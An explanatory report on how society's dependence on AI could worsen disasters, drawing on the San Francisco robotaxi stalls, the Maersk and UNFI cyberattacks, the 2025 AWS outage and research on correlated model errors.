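# How dependence on AI could make other catastrophes worse

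## What does it mean for AI dependence to make a disaster worse?

Hospitals, power grids, supply chains and offices increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI), much of which runs in a limited number of large computing sites. A war, solar storm or pandemic can make that AI unavailable or unreliable when people most need it, adding to the harm the disaster itself causes. This happened on a small scale on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Driverless taxis stalled in the streets, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

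*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Waymo had 829 of its taxis in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of those cases the car eventually drove on, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 times when someone had to come and retrieve a car. At the substation, the first firefighters to arrive had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so that more units could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

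The cars' software had not crashed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask a human for confirmation first, and that Saturday the requests bunched together and formed a backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The outage also hit cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and this may have made human help harder to reach.

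### Dependence and use

A service's dependence on AI is how much its output falls when it loses AI, after its fallback has taken over what it can. A fallback is another way to deliver the service when the usual system fails, such as paper records, manual control or an AI model running on the service's own computers.

An organization can use AI heavily without depending on it much. Two hypothetical hospitals both run AI on every chest scan. In the first, radiologists still read every scan and the software only reorders the queue, so the hospital would get through 95% of its normal work without it, and its dependence is 5%. The second has let half its radiologists go and would get through 40%, so its dependence is 60%. Both hospitals would give the same answer to a survey that asked only whether they use AI.

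Dependence also varies with the size of the emergency. According to Waymo, its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, but they became a bottleneck in a large one. A drill held under normal conditions can therefore make a fallback look more reliable than it would be in a large emergency.

A service can depend on AI without using it directly. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit distinguish first-order dependence, where a supplier serves a user directly, from second-order dependence, where the user relies on whatever the supplier needs to operate. If an electric utility cannot balance its grid without AI, every water pump on that grid also depends on AI. Lewis and Petit call it an interdependency when two systems need each other. They also describe geographic dependency, in which one system's failure harms another only because they are in the same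 place. The San Francisco ambulance had this kind of dependency, since its crew did not need the driverless taxi but did need the road.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers split risk into parts. A hazard is the process or event that may do the damage, such as an earthquake or an epidemic. Exposure is the people, housing, production capacity and other assets that lie where the hazard strikes. Vulnerability covers the characteristics that make them more susceptible to harm. These definitions follow PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, which adds the word "capacity" for the strengths and resources a society can use to manage the risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, carry the scheme over to extreme risks and write it as a product:

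risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Some researchers argue that work on extreme risks has focused too much on hazards, meaning single dramatic events, when weaknesses inside human systems may contribute more to a collapse. They have not measured this, but their argument explains why dependence on AI deserves separate study even though it causes no deaths in ordinary times.

Dependence on AI is a vulnerability because it changes how badly a given solar storm hurts people, without making the storm more likely or putting more people in its path. A computing site on a flood plain counts as exposure, a hospital's inability to work without that site counts as vulnerability, and a good fallback counts as capacity. These categories can overlap. In a war, for instance, an enemy may strike data centers because so much depends on them, in which case dependence also raises the hazard.

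### The vulnerability multiplier

If dependence on AI doesn't change hazard or exposure, those two terms cancel when we divide the risk with dependence by the risk without it, leaving a ratio of vulnerabilities. The vulnerability multiplier is this ratio for a single disaster. It equals the harm the disaster does with dependence on AI divided by the harm the same disaster would do without it.

This example uses invented figures and measures harm in service-days, each equal to a full day of normal output lost. A disaster cuts a service's output to 80% of normal for 10 days, a loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 service-days. When the same disaster hits a service that depends on AI and the AI also fails, output falls to 50% of normal for 20 days, a loss of 0.5 × 20 = 10 service-days. The multiplier is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, because the shortfall is 2.5 times as deep and lasts twice as long.

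| Situation (invented figures) | Output | Days | Service-days lost | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dependence on AI | 80% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| AI lost | 50% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| AI lost, better fallback | 70% | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| AI lost, faster repair | 50% | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| AI survives and helps the response | 85% | 8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Better fallback and faster repair each bring the multiplier down to 3 in this example, and together they bring it to 1.8.

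When AI keeps working and helps, the multiplier drops below 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that this can happen, citing AI support for early detection, rapid response and containment of biological threats. Most of these benefits are still potential, but in 2025 Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for software flaws, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one.

The same service can have a multiplier of 0.6 in a disaster where its AI keeps working and 5 in one where the AI fails. If p is the share of disasters in which the AI keeps working, and all the disasters are the same size, the average harm equals that of the no-dependence case when 0.6p + 5(1 − p) = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.91. On these figures, dependence on AI could reduce the harm in nine disasters out of ten and still cause slightly more harm overall.

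The phrase "without it" doesn't specify whether to measure losses against the service's normal output before or after it adopted AI. Suppose AI had raised that output by 30% before the disaster. Half of the new normal is then 65% of the old one, so measured against the old level, the loss is 0.35 × 20 = 7 service-days and the multiplier is 3.5 instead of 5. The right baseline depends on whether people have come to need the extra output. A hospital that now treats 30% more patients probably has to count its losses against the higher level, but one that only shortened its waiting list for routine checks may not.

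Service-days are also a crude measure of harm, because the tenth day without a service can hurt far more than the first. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) models harm as growing along slow, linear or rapid curves. If a failure's impact eventually peaks at 9 on the paper's nine-point scale, then halfway to that peak it has reached 4.5 on the linear curve but only 3 on the slow one. On the slow curve, most of the damage comes late, so a fallback that lasts a few days can prevent little of it if repairs take weeks. The multiplier is also only a ratio, so its importance depends on how bad the disaster already is. A brief local outage made five times worse may still be a nuisance, while even a modest multiplier matters for a disaster that is already close to a global catastrophe,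 meaning one that kills a large share of humanity.

Nobody can calculate the multiplier for San Francisco. SFMTA concedes that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. Waymos obstructed an ambulance and two fire responses, so the multiplier for the city's emergency response was probably above 1, but probably not far above it.

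### What AI runs on

Whether a disaster cuts off access to AI depends on where the AI runs. Training creates a model by adjusting it against large amounts of data, so a disaster that halts training delays the next model. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and halting it stops the service people are using now.

Both jobs usually run on AI accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs (graphics processing units), suited to the calculations AI models need. The chips sit in data centers, buildings full of servers with the power and cooling they need. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the network, group their data centers by area into cloud regions. An availability zone is a part of a region that the company builds to fail separately from the other parts. If a hospital's software can run in two zones, it should keep working after a fire in one building. A flood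 or blackout across the whole area may take out both zones, and if the hospital's own network connection is cut, it can't reach either one.

A local model runs on the user's own equipment without a network connection. It still needs electricity and a working machine, but it can keep working if a distant data center fails. Systems with local equipment can still depend on remote help, though. Waymo's cars drive themselves but still ended up waiting for remote assistance.

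### Four ways the extra harm arises

In the simplest case, the disaster makes the AI that people depend on unavailable. It destroys or floods a data center, cuts off its electricity or cooling, or breaks the connection between the model and its users. This can affect people far from the visible damage, since a clinic on dry ground can lose access to a model that runs in a flooded city.

AI can also keep running but give wrong answers, because a disaster can produce conditions that the model's training data barely cover. The San Francisco cars had a mild version of this problem, because they could request help. Their requests overwhelmed the people responding, but also showed them that something was wrong. When a forecasting model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, its users have no reason to start the fallback.

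The fallback itself can also decay while nobody needs it. Staff leave, paper forms disappear, and people who once did the work by hand lose the skill through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) give a related warning about the environment, finding that AI can erode local and Indigenous knowledge. The decay has no visible effect until the fallback is needed, so it can become severe before anyone notices.

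Finally, losing AI can slow repairs and prolong the original disaster if crews use it to find faults, schedule work or route spare parts. Stergiopoulos and colleagues call it an "escalating failure" when one disruption makes a separate one more severe or slower to fix. The Waymo at the burning substation was nearly a literal example. The fire caused the blackout, and the driverless car then took up the time of firefighters who had come to put out the fire.

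In the worked example, the loss of AI, AI errors and a decayed fallback all push output down from 80% toward 50%, while slower repair extends the disruption from 10 days to 20. The total loss is the drop in output multiplied by its duration, so a service with both a deeper drop and a slower repair loses much more than either alone would suggest.

### Common-mode failure and cascade

Many services can fail together in two ways. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness. In a cascade, one system's failure causes failures in others that depend on it.

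Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe a 2004 accident in Rome that involved both a common-mode failure and a cascade. A broken pipe flooded a major telecommunications site. The main power supply failed, water kept the backup generators from starting, and the batteries were damaged too. This was a common-mode failure because one flood disabled three power supplies meant to back each other up. Fiumicino Airport then had to close its check-in, ticketing and baggage services, banks and post offices ran late, and the city's power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. These disruptions were a cascade because they resulted from the failure of the telecommunications site, not from flooding at each location.

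San Francisco's taxis showed the same mixture on a smaller scale. Cars running the same software were caught in the same blackout and sent requests for help at the same time. Some then blocked others, as a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for remote staff whose system treats each car as a separate problem.

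Cascading failures seem to be common but short. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite failure statistics, drawn from media reports, in which infrastructure four or five links from the origin is rarely affected. Their formula for the risk at the end of a chain suggests why. It multiplies the impact there by the likelihood of every link before it, so if each link passes the failure on half the time (an invented figure), the failure crosses four links one time in sixteen. This is mildly reassuring, but less so for AI, because a widely shared model can put hospitals, banks and warehouses all one link away from the same fault. Schön and colleagues note that a few leading models and datasets dominate the field.

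*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI in infrastructure and warns that failures that merely coincide do not demonstrate a cascade. It also points out that expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose ten hospitals each lose their AI one day in a hundred, again an invented figure. On any given day, an average of 0.1 hospitals are without AI, whether or not they share a supplier. But the chance that all ten lose it on the same day is one in 10²⁰ if they have ten unconnected suppliers, and one in a hundred if they share one. When all ten lose it together, no hospital can take a neighbor's overflow, so each hospital's own losses grow and the simple average no longer holds.

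### Evidence from ordinary digital systems

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from failures of ordinary digital systems, such as telephone networks, hospital records and cloud services. There are still few well-documented cases of a service losing AI during a disaster. Applying the evidence from ordinary systems to AI depends on several assumptions, and apparently no one has tested directly whether it applies.

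The AI has to run on the same kind of equipment as the system that failed. This is nearly always true for AI in a data center, since a flood or a power cut can disable a server that runs a model as easily as one that stores records, but it is much less true of a local model.

For the comparison to hold, the service must also depend on the AI about as heavily as it depended on the older system. This assumption is the one most likely to make the comparison exaggerate the harm of losing the AI. A hospital that loses its patient records loses access to test results, drug orders and allergies all at once, while losing an AI tool that drafts doctors' notes would mean doctors spend more time typing.

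The fallbacks also have to be similar, and differences between them may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Paper can replace a records screen, but where AI does work that calls for judgment, such as reading a scan or rerouting a supply chain, the fallback is a trained person, and a hospital can't keep trained people idle until it needs them.

Last, people have to notice the failure. Staff see a blank screen within minutes, but a wrong forecast is harder to spot because it looks much like a right one. Records of past outages can therefore help estimate what happens when AI stops working, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when it keeps running and is wrong.

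## How far do essential services already rely on AI?

In 2026, most essential services could probably keep running without AI, though more slowly and at higher cost. AI has spread through logistics, medicine and grid operation, but there it mostly supports people and older software that could carry on without it. It has also spread through expert work. Programmers have gone furthest in adopting it, and at the leading AI laboratories it now writes most of the new code.

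### What AI does in each field

Older machine learning systems learn one narrow task from past data, such as forecasting demand, choosing delivery routes or spotting a tumor on a scan. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, read and write text and computer code. Agents use these models to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. According to a workshop report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, operators of critical infrastructure have used prediction and anomaly-detection tools for many years. Newer uses include customer chatbots, summaries of security threats, faster programming and agents.

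Organizations probably depend more on AI tools they have used for longer. A company that installed a forecasting model ten years ago may no longer employ anyone who made the forecasts by hand, while one that bought a chatbot last year probably still employs the people who used to do the chatbot's work.

In logistics, the older kind of AI forecasts demand, sets stock levels and plans routes, while language models handle documents and customer questions. Without the forecasts, work would slow but not stop, because a warehouse could reorder roughly what it sold last week, though with more waste and more empty shelves. Maersk's *The fragility of today’s supply chains* (2025) reports that many supply chains still ran on manual processes and spreadsheets during the pandemic. Maersk sells logistics services, and the article urges customers toward a "complete digital transformation".

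In medicine, AI reads images and increasingly does paperwork. If it failed, most care would continue, because doctors can write their own notes and look up research, but they would work longer hours or see fewer patients. Image reading would slow more at hospitals that have cut radiologists.

Utilities use AI to balance electrical load and detect unusual behavior on the grid, according to security analyst Anna Corsaro in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, though she doesn't say how many. Grid operators balanced supply and demand long before machine learning, using conventional control software and human dispatchers. Without AI, they would probably keep the power on but need more spare generation on standby, because their forecasts would be worse.

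Programmers, engineers and analysts use language models to write code, check designs and summarize evidence, and they delegate some whole tasks to AI agents. If the models disappeared, finished software and bridges would still work, but new work would slow, drastically in some teams.

### Why adoption surveys do not measure dependence

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% use AI for at least one task at work. In the summary, the association writes that over 80% "currently use AI", but this figure includes another 9% who are unsure which AI tools their practice offers.

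Most of this use also takes place outside treatment itself. The most common task, at 39%, is summarizing research and standards of care, and 28% use AI to write up visits, charts and billing codes. Only 17% use it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures don't measure how much care would stop without AI.

Surveys can also miss dependence on AI because respondents may not know that a scheduling system or a scanner contains machine learning, or that a supplier relies on it.

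A better test is to remove the system and measure how far output falls. Few organizations would do this on purpose, but cyberattacks have cut off two large logistics companies from their main business systems, including the basic software for taking orders. The damage was probably greater than a similar company would suffer today from losing AI alone.

### Maersk in 2017

Maersk, a Danish company, ships about one in five of the world's containers. On June 27, 2017, it lost most of its computers to NotPetya, a program that made files permanently unreadable. Hackers, probably working for Russian military intelligence, had hidden it in updates to a Ukrainian tax program that Maersk had installed on a computer in Odessa.

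*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the attack paralyzed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Cranes could not load or unload, trucks queued outside and refrigerated containers needed temporary power. Customers could not book shipments online. Ships already at sea sailed normally, as chief executive Søren Skou told investors. Staff tracked cargo on paper and Post-it notes, and took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

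According to Skou, affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. That figure seems too low for at least one terminal. The Los Angeles Times article *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed from June 27 to July 1.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company handled 80% of its normal volume by hand during 10 days without IT, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. On those figures, Maersk lost 0.2 × 10 = 2 service-days, and its dependence on all its IT together was about 20%. The 80% figure is the company's own estimate and an average; output at closed terminals was zero.

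Maersk's recovery time depends on what one counts as recovery. The company installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in 10 days, and Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, the consulting firm that helped, gives five weeks for rebuilding all of the company's technology. Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months.

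Maersk's recovery could have taken longer. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, stored the map of the network and the list of who could use what. Maersk had set them up to restore one another, which works when one fails but not when an attack wipes them all at once (a common-mode failure). One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the office. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and a colleague flew it to Britain.

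The company reported a cost of $250 million to $300 million in its third-quarter results, which are summarized in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*. That was about 3% to 4% of the transport division's revenue that quarter. Most of the impact came in July and August, after the terminals had reopened. This excludes other companies' losses. Steinberg and colleagues cite the head of a US trucking association, who estimated that truckers alone lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed.

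Maersk's fallback worked partly because the company was not yet fully digital. In Maersk's *2017 Annual Report*, Snabe describes the underlying processes in shipping as "largely manual, paper-based". More than 90% of orders already came through the internet, but many people handling containers still used paper every day. Snabe expected this to change as documents went fully digital and ships became autonomous, and warned that human resilience would then no longer be enough.

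### UNFI in 2025

United Natural Foods (UNFI) is the main supplier to the US grocery chain Whole Foods. Greig reports in *Whole Foods supplier making progress on restoration after cyberattack left shelves empty* that it serves more than 30,000 locations from 55 warehouses and distribution centers. UNFI noticed intruders in its network on June 5, 2025, and had shut the whole network down by the evening of June 6.

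The shutdown stopped ordering, warehouse picking and shipping nationwide at the same time. A forklift operator told Bloomberg, whose report appears in Carrier Management (2025), that managers could not call workers while the systems were down, so workers came in on Friday only to go home again. Some drivers returned on Sunday and prepared shipments with pen and paper. A group of food co-ops asked UNFI to send only its top-selling products. This is a sensible way to ration a slow manual process, but stores then run out of everything else. By Monday, a Whole Foods in Manhattan had no ice cream, white bread or yogurt in the usual places.

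The outage also disrupted pharmacies at Cub, a Minnesota supermarket chain that UNFI owns. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Cyberattack on grocery wholesaler empties shelves at some Twin Cities stores* (2025) reports that the pharmacies were back online by the following Wednesday, but with delays.

UNFI restored its main electronic ordering systems by June 16, ten days after the shutdown, and its core systems by June 26. In mid-July its chief executive, Sandy Douglas, told investors that deliveries were at or close to earlier levels, though some distribution centers still lagged. *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025) put lost sales at $350 million to $400 million and the pre-tax loss at $65 million to $75 million. Of that loss, $40 million to $50 million came from the lost sales, about $20 million from manual work, overtime, spoiled food and other extra operating costs, and only $5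 million from hiring outside experts to help fix the problem.

UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* (2025) forecast sales of about $31.7 billion for the year, or $87 million a day, so the lost sales equal four to five days of normal business. Over the 20 days between shutdown and recovery, this is a shortfall of 20% to 23%, close to Maersk's. The shortfall must have been much deeper in the first days, and if grocers later bought some of what they had missed, lost sales understate the shortfall.

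UNFI recovered financially, earning $35 million in the quarter that ended on August 1, 2026, after losing $87 million in the same quarter a year earlier (The Shelby Report, 2026).

Both companies had help that a wider disaster might remove. Maersk's customers accepted improvised bookings, UNFI's suppliers and grocers worked out substitutes, and consultants were available. Power, phones and the public internet also kept working almost everywhere. The same manual methods would probably have achieved less if a disaster had hit all shippers or all food distributors at once.

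### How optional use becomes dependence

Organizations usually come to depend on AI without deciding to, through several separate changes that each save money or time but together weaken their ability to operate without it.

Staff often come to rely on a tool through habit, checking its advice less as it keeps turning out right. Corsaro argues that in this way a recommendation engine "gradually becomes a de facto decision-maker", and that organizations rarely document the shift. Corsaro names no utility where this happened, but the argument is plausible, and it would explain how managers could miss the need for a fallback.

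Then volume grows and staff numbers fall. Suppose ten planners each process 100 orders a day, 1,000 in all, and AI lets the same ten handle 5,000. If the AI fails, they can still process 1,000, which is 20% of the new normal. The company's dependence is 80%, even though nobody has left or lost any skill. If the company has also cut the team to two planners, they can process 200 orders, and dependence rises to 96%. (These figures are invented, and they assume that customers have come to need the extra orders.)

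Paper procedures lapse while they go unused, because nobody wants to maintain the forms and phone lists. The missing piece can be as small as a way to call warehouse staff, which UNFI's managers lacked.

A company that trusts its forecasts can also hold less inventory, which saves money and reduces waste but leaves less time to repair a failure. If deliveries stop for ten days, a store that has cut its supply of canned food from ten days' worth to three will have none for a week. Andrew Howell of the security firm SentinelOne made the same point about UNFI, describing just-in-time delivery as a kind of magic that turns out to be frail.

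Finally, the work speeds up until people can't keep up. Snabe said that a Maersk ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers reached a port every 15 minutes on average. People handled most of that traffic for 10 days, but they would be much less likely to keep up with a system designed from the start around decisions made in seconds.

Programming at the leading AI laboratories has gone furthest in this direction. AI writes most of the new code, and engineers increasingly direct and review it. A team's dependence on AI is the share of its output that it would lose without AI, which can differ from the share of code that AI writes. For example, a team that wrote 100 features a year before AI might now produce 400, with AI writing 80% of them. Without AI it would fall back to about 100, so its dependence is about 75%. If the team had kept its output at 100 and let AI write 80 of those features,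 it could still produce 100 without AI. In practice, the team producing 400 might fall below 100 if it lost AI, because its engineers would also have to maintain a large body of code that they had reviewed but not written.

### Grading the four fields

The grades below are judgments about typical organizations in 2026, and they concern the loss of AI alone, with other software still working.

| Field | Dependence on AI | Main reason |
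| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Weak | Most use is paperwork and research summaries, and clinicians can still do both |
| Grid operation | Weak to moderate | Conventional controls and human dispatchers remain, but forecasts would get worse |
| Logistics | Moderate | Forecasts and routing support thin stocks and fast schedules, though people can handle much of the volume for a while |
| Expert work | Moderate, and strong in programming at AI laboratories | Output has grown beyond what the same people could produce by hand |

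The grade for logistics has the strongest evidence, because two companies lost far more than their AI and still handled roughly four-fifths of their normal business. Both had staff who could improvise, however, and a heavily automated warehouse might do much worse. The grade for the grid is the least certain, because it is based on how grids worked before AI and not on a recorded case of an operator losing AI.

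The ranking would change if the grades measured harm instead of lost output. If an AI laboratory lost three-quarters of its programming capacity for a week, the main effect would be late products, but a grid that lost even a few percent of its output at the wrong moment could leave a hospital without power.

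## How concentrated is AI, and what happens when a shared part fails?

In 2026, three companies receive about two-thirds of business spending on cloud infrastructure, and three developers supply most of the language models that businesses pay for. Each is probably more reliable than the server rooms it replaces, but when one fails, many organizations lose AI at the same time and can't easily cover for one another.

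### Clouds, models and sites

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Their share was 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI. Companies also still do much of their computing themselves. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate that 36% of computing work ran in the cloud in 2025 and another 36% ran on companies' own premises. AI probably depends on the cloud more than ordinary software does, because few organizations own enough accelerators to run the largest models.

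A customer that keeps a live copy of its system in another cloud region can switch to it in minutes. Restoring from a backup takes hours or days, and rebuilding for a different provider probably takes months, since each provider has its own databases and security settings. The other providers may also lack the capacity to take on a large provider's customers. Amazon's share of cloud spending was 28% at the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. If spending roughly tracks capacity and all of Amazon's customers moved at once, the other providers would have to carry 28 ÷ 72 = 39% more work, and they are unlikely to keep that much equipment idle.

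Model developers are even more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic had 40% of the business market for language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Switching is easier here. A company whose software already works with several models can redirect its requests within minutes, though one that has tuned its instructions to a single model may need weeks to test a replacement.

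A customer who switches AI developers may still depend on the same data center. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, for example, so models from two developers can run in one cloud region. Some AI developers are also becoming cloud providers. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten cloud infrastructure providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

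Data centers are the hardest part to replace. A new one usually takes a year or more to build, and its chips come from a handful of factories. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database and China 15%, though the database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) found public cloud regions with AI accelerators in just over 30 countries. Users everywhere else must rent from abroad, which they can do only while the cables work and governments allow it.

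### Why backups fail together

An organization worried about this can sign up with more than one supplier, but how much that helps depends on what the suppliers share.

Suppose each of three AI systems is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely, all three are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one part in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each system's 1% downtime comes from a shared cause that always stops all three, such as a fault in a cloud region they all use. That cause alone stops all three for 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, or one part in a thousand. The remaining failures, if independent, all coincide for another 0.009³ of the time, which is less than one part in a million.

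| Setup (invented figures) | Share of time with no AI | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system | 1 in 100 | 3.7 days |
| Three systems, independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| Three systems, a tenth of downtime shared | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| Four systems, a tenth of downtime shared | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours |

The fourth system adds almost nothing, because the shared cause stops it too. Money spent on removing the shared cause would do far more.

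Both calculations are simplified, since fully independent suppliers probably don't exist and a real shared cause might stop only two of the three systems. Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI services' downtime is shared. But even if only 1% is, all three systems are down together about 100 times as often as they would be if they failed independently. The shared fraction is probably higher during a disaster than in ordinary outage records, because a disaster is itself a shared cause.

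### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS has its largest cluster of customers in northern Virginia. On the night of October 19, 2025, a software fault there stopped DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a safeguard.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a service's name into the addresses of its servers. AWS updates these addresses automatically. One program writes plans listing which servers should take traffic, and three copies of another program, each in a different availability zone, apply the newest plan. AWS runs three copies so that updates continue if a zone fails.

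That night one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. Because its check was out of date, the slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted that old plan, which left the address record empty and blocked all three copies from making further updates. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, new connections to the database began to fail because they had no address to go to.

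Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Most of the outage came after that.

AWS rents out servers through a service called EC2, whose management system has to check in with every physical machine every few minutes. Those checks depended on the DynamoDB database and failed when it did. Rented servers that were already running kept working, but the physical machines' registrations gradually lapsed, and the system couldn't start new rented servers. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to re-register so many machines that its attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests, restarted parts of the system and had every machine registered again by 5:28 a.m.

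New servers then started up before their network settings arrived. Automated health checks wrongly flagged working equipment as broken and took it out of service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m. and the last of the main services at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after the first fault. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited until early the next morning for it to recover.

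heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage took down the messaging app Signal for hours, along with Prime video streaming and Amazon Music. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. Some failures reached other AWS regions. For about an hour and a half, some Redshift users in every region could not run queries because the software looked up their permissions in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Virginia lagged.

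In a disaster, the inability to start new servers would probably matter most. An emergency service that suddenly has five times its usual demand needs more servers, and the ability to start them was among the last things to recover. Keeping copies in other regions also protects less against bad software than against fire or flood. AWS switched off the address-updating software worldwide until it could fix the flaw, which suggests that other regions ran the same code.

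### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a run of failures hit large US companies and government agencies. The first disrupted Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. (News reports date it to November 11, and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) to November 12.) A hidden defect made network servers freeze under heavy load. This happened when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reports that recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online, much as the backlog at AWS had done.

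On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted nearly all departures nationwide for almost five hours. A flood of connection attempts had made the network unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that control long-distance traffic, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The FAA's early findings pointed to equipment at just two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, and the network stabilized once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, but the maker of one device says it worked as configured. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

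A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on November 16. The next day an internal update interrupted some Apple services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network that carries classified messages.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, though the timing had made many people suspect a single cause. The published explanations support this finding, since a server defect, a router conflict and a failed patch have little in common. Microsoft also said that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage.

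AI played an indirect part in the NSA's network disruption. It had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organizations rushed to install fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to restart properly after patching. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

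This link is well supported only for the NSA, but it shows how AI could create common-mode failures even if no one depends on AI. As AI finds flaws in widely used software faster, thousands of organizations more often have to change the same code in the same week, with little time for testing. A faulty fix can stop the main system and its backup together, much as a bad update from the security firm CrowdStrike stopped millions of computers in 2024.

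### Algorithmic monoculture

Organizations that share a model can also fail together while the model is running normally, because they all repeat its mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a field with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two employers hire in turn from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, somewhat less accurate, human evaluator. The algorithm is the better choice for either employer alone. But if both use it, the second employer always gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would judge the remaining candidates independently. Under some conditions, both employers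 choose the algorithm and, on average, hire worse people than if both had used humans. This loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

Using different models may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-choice questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

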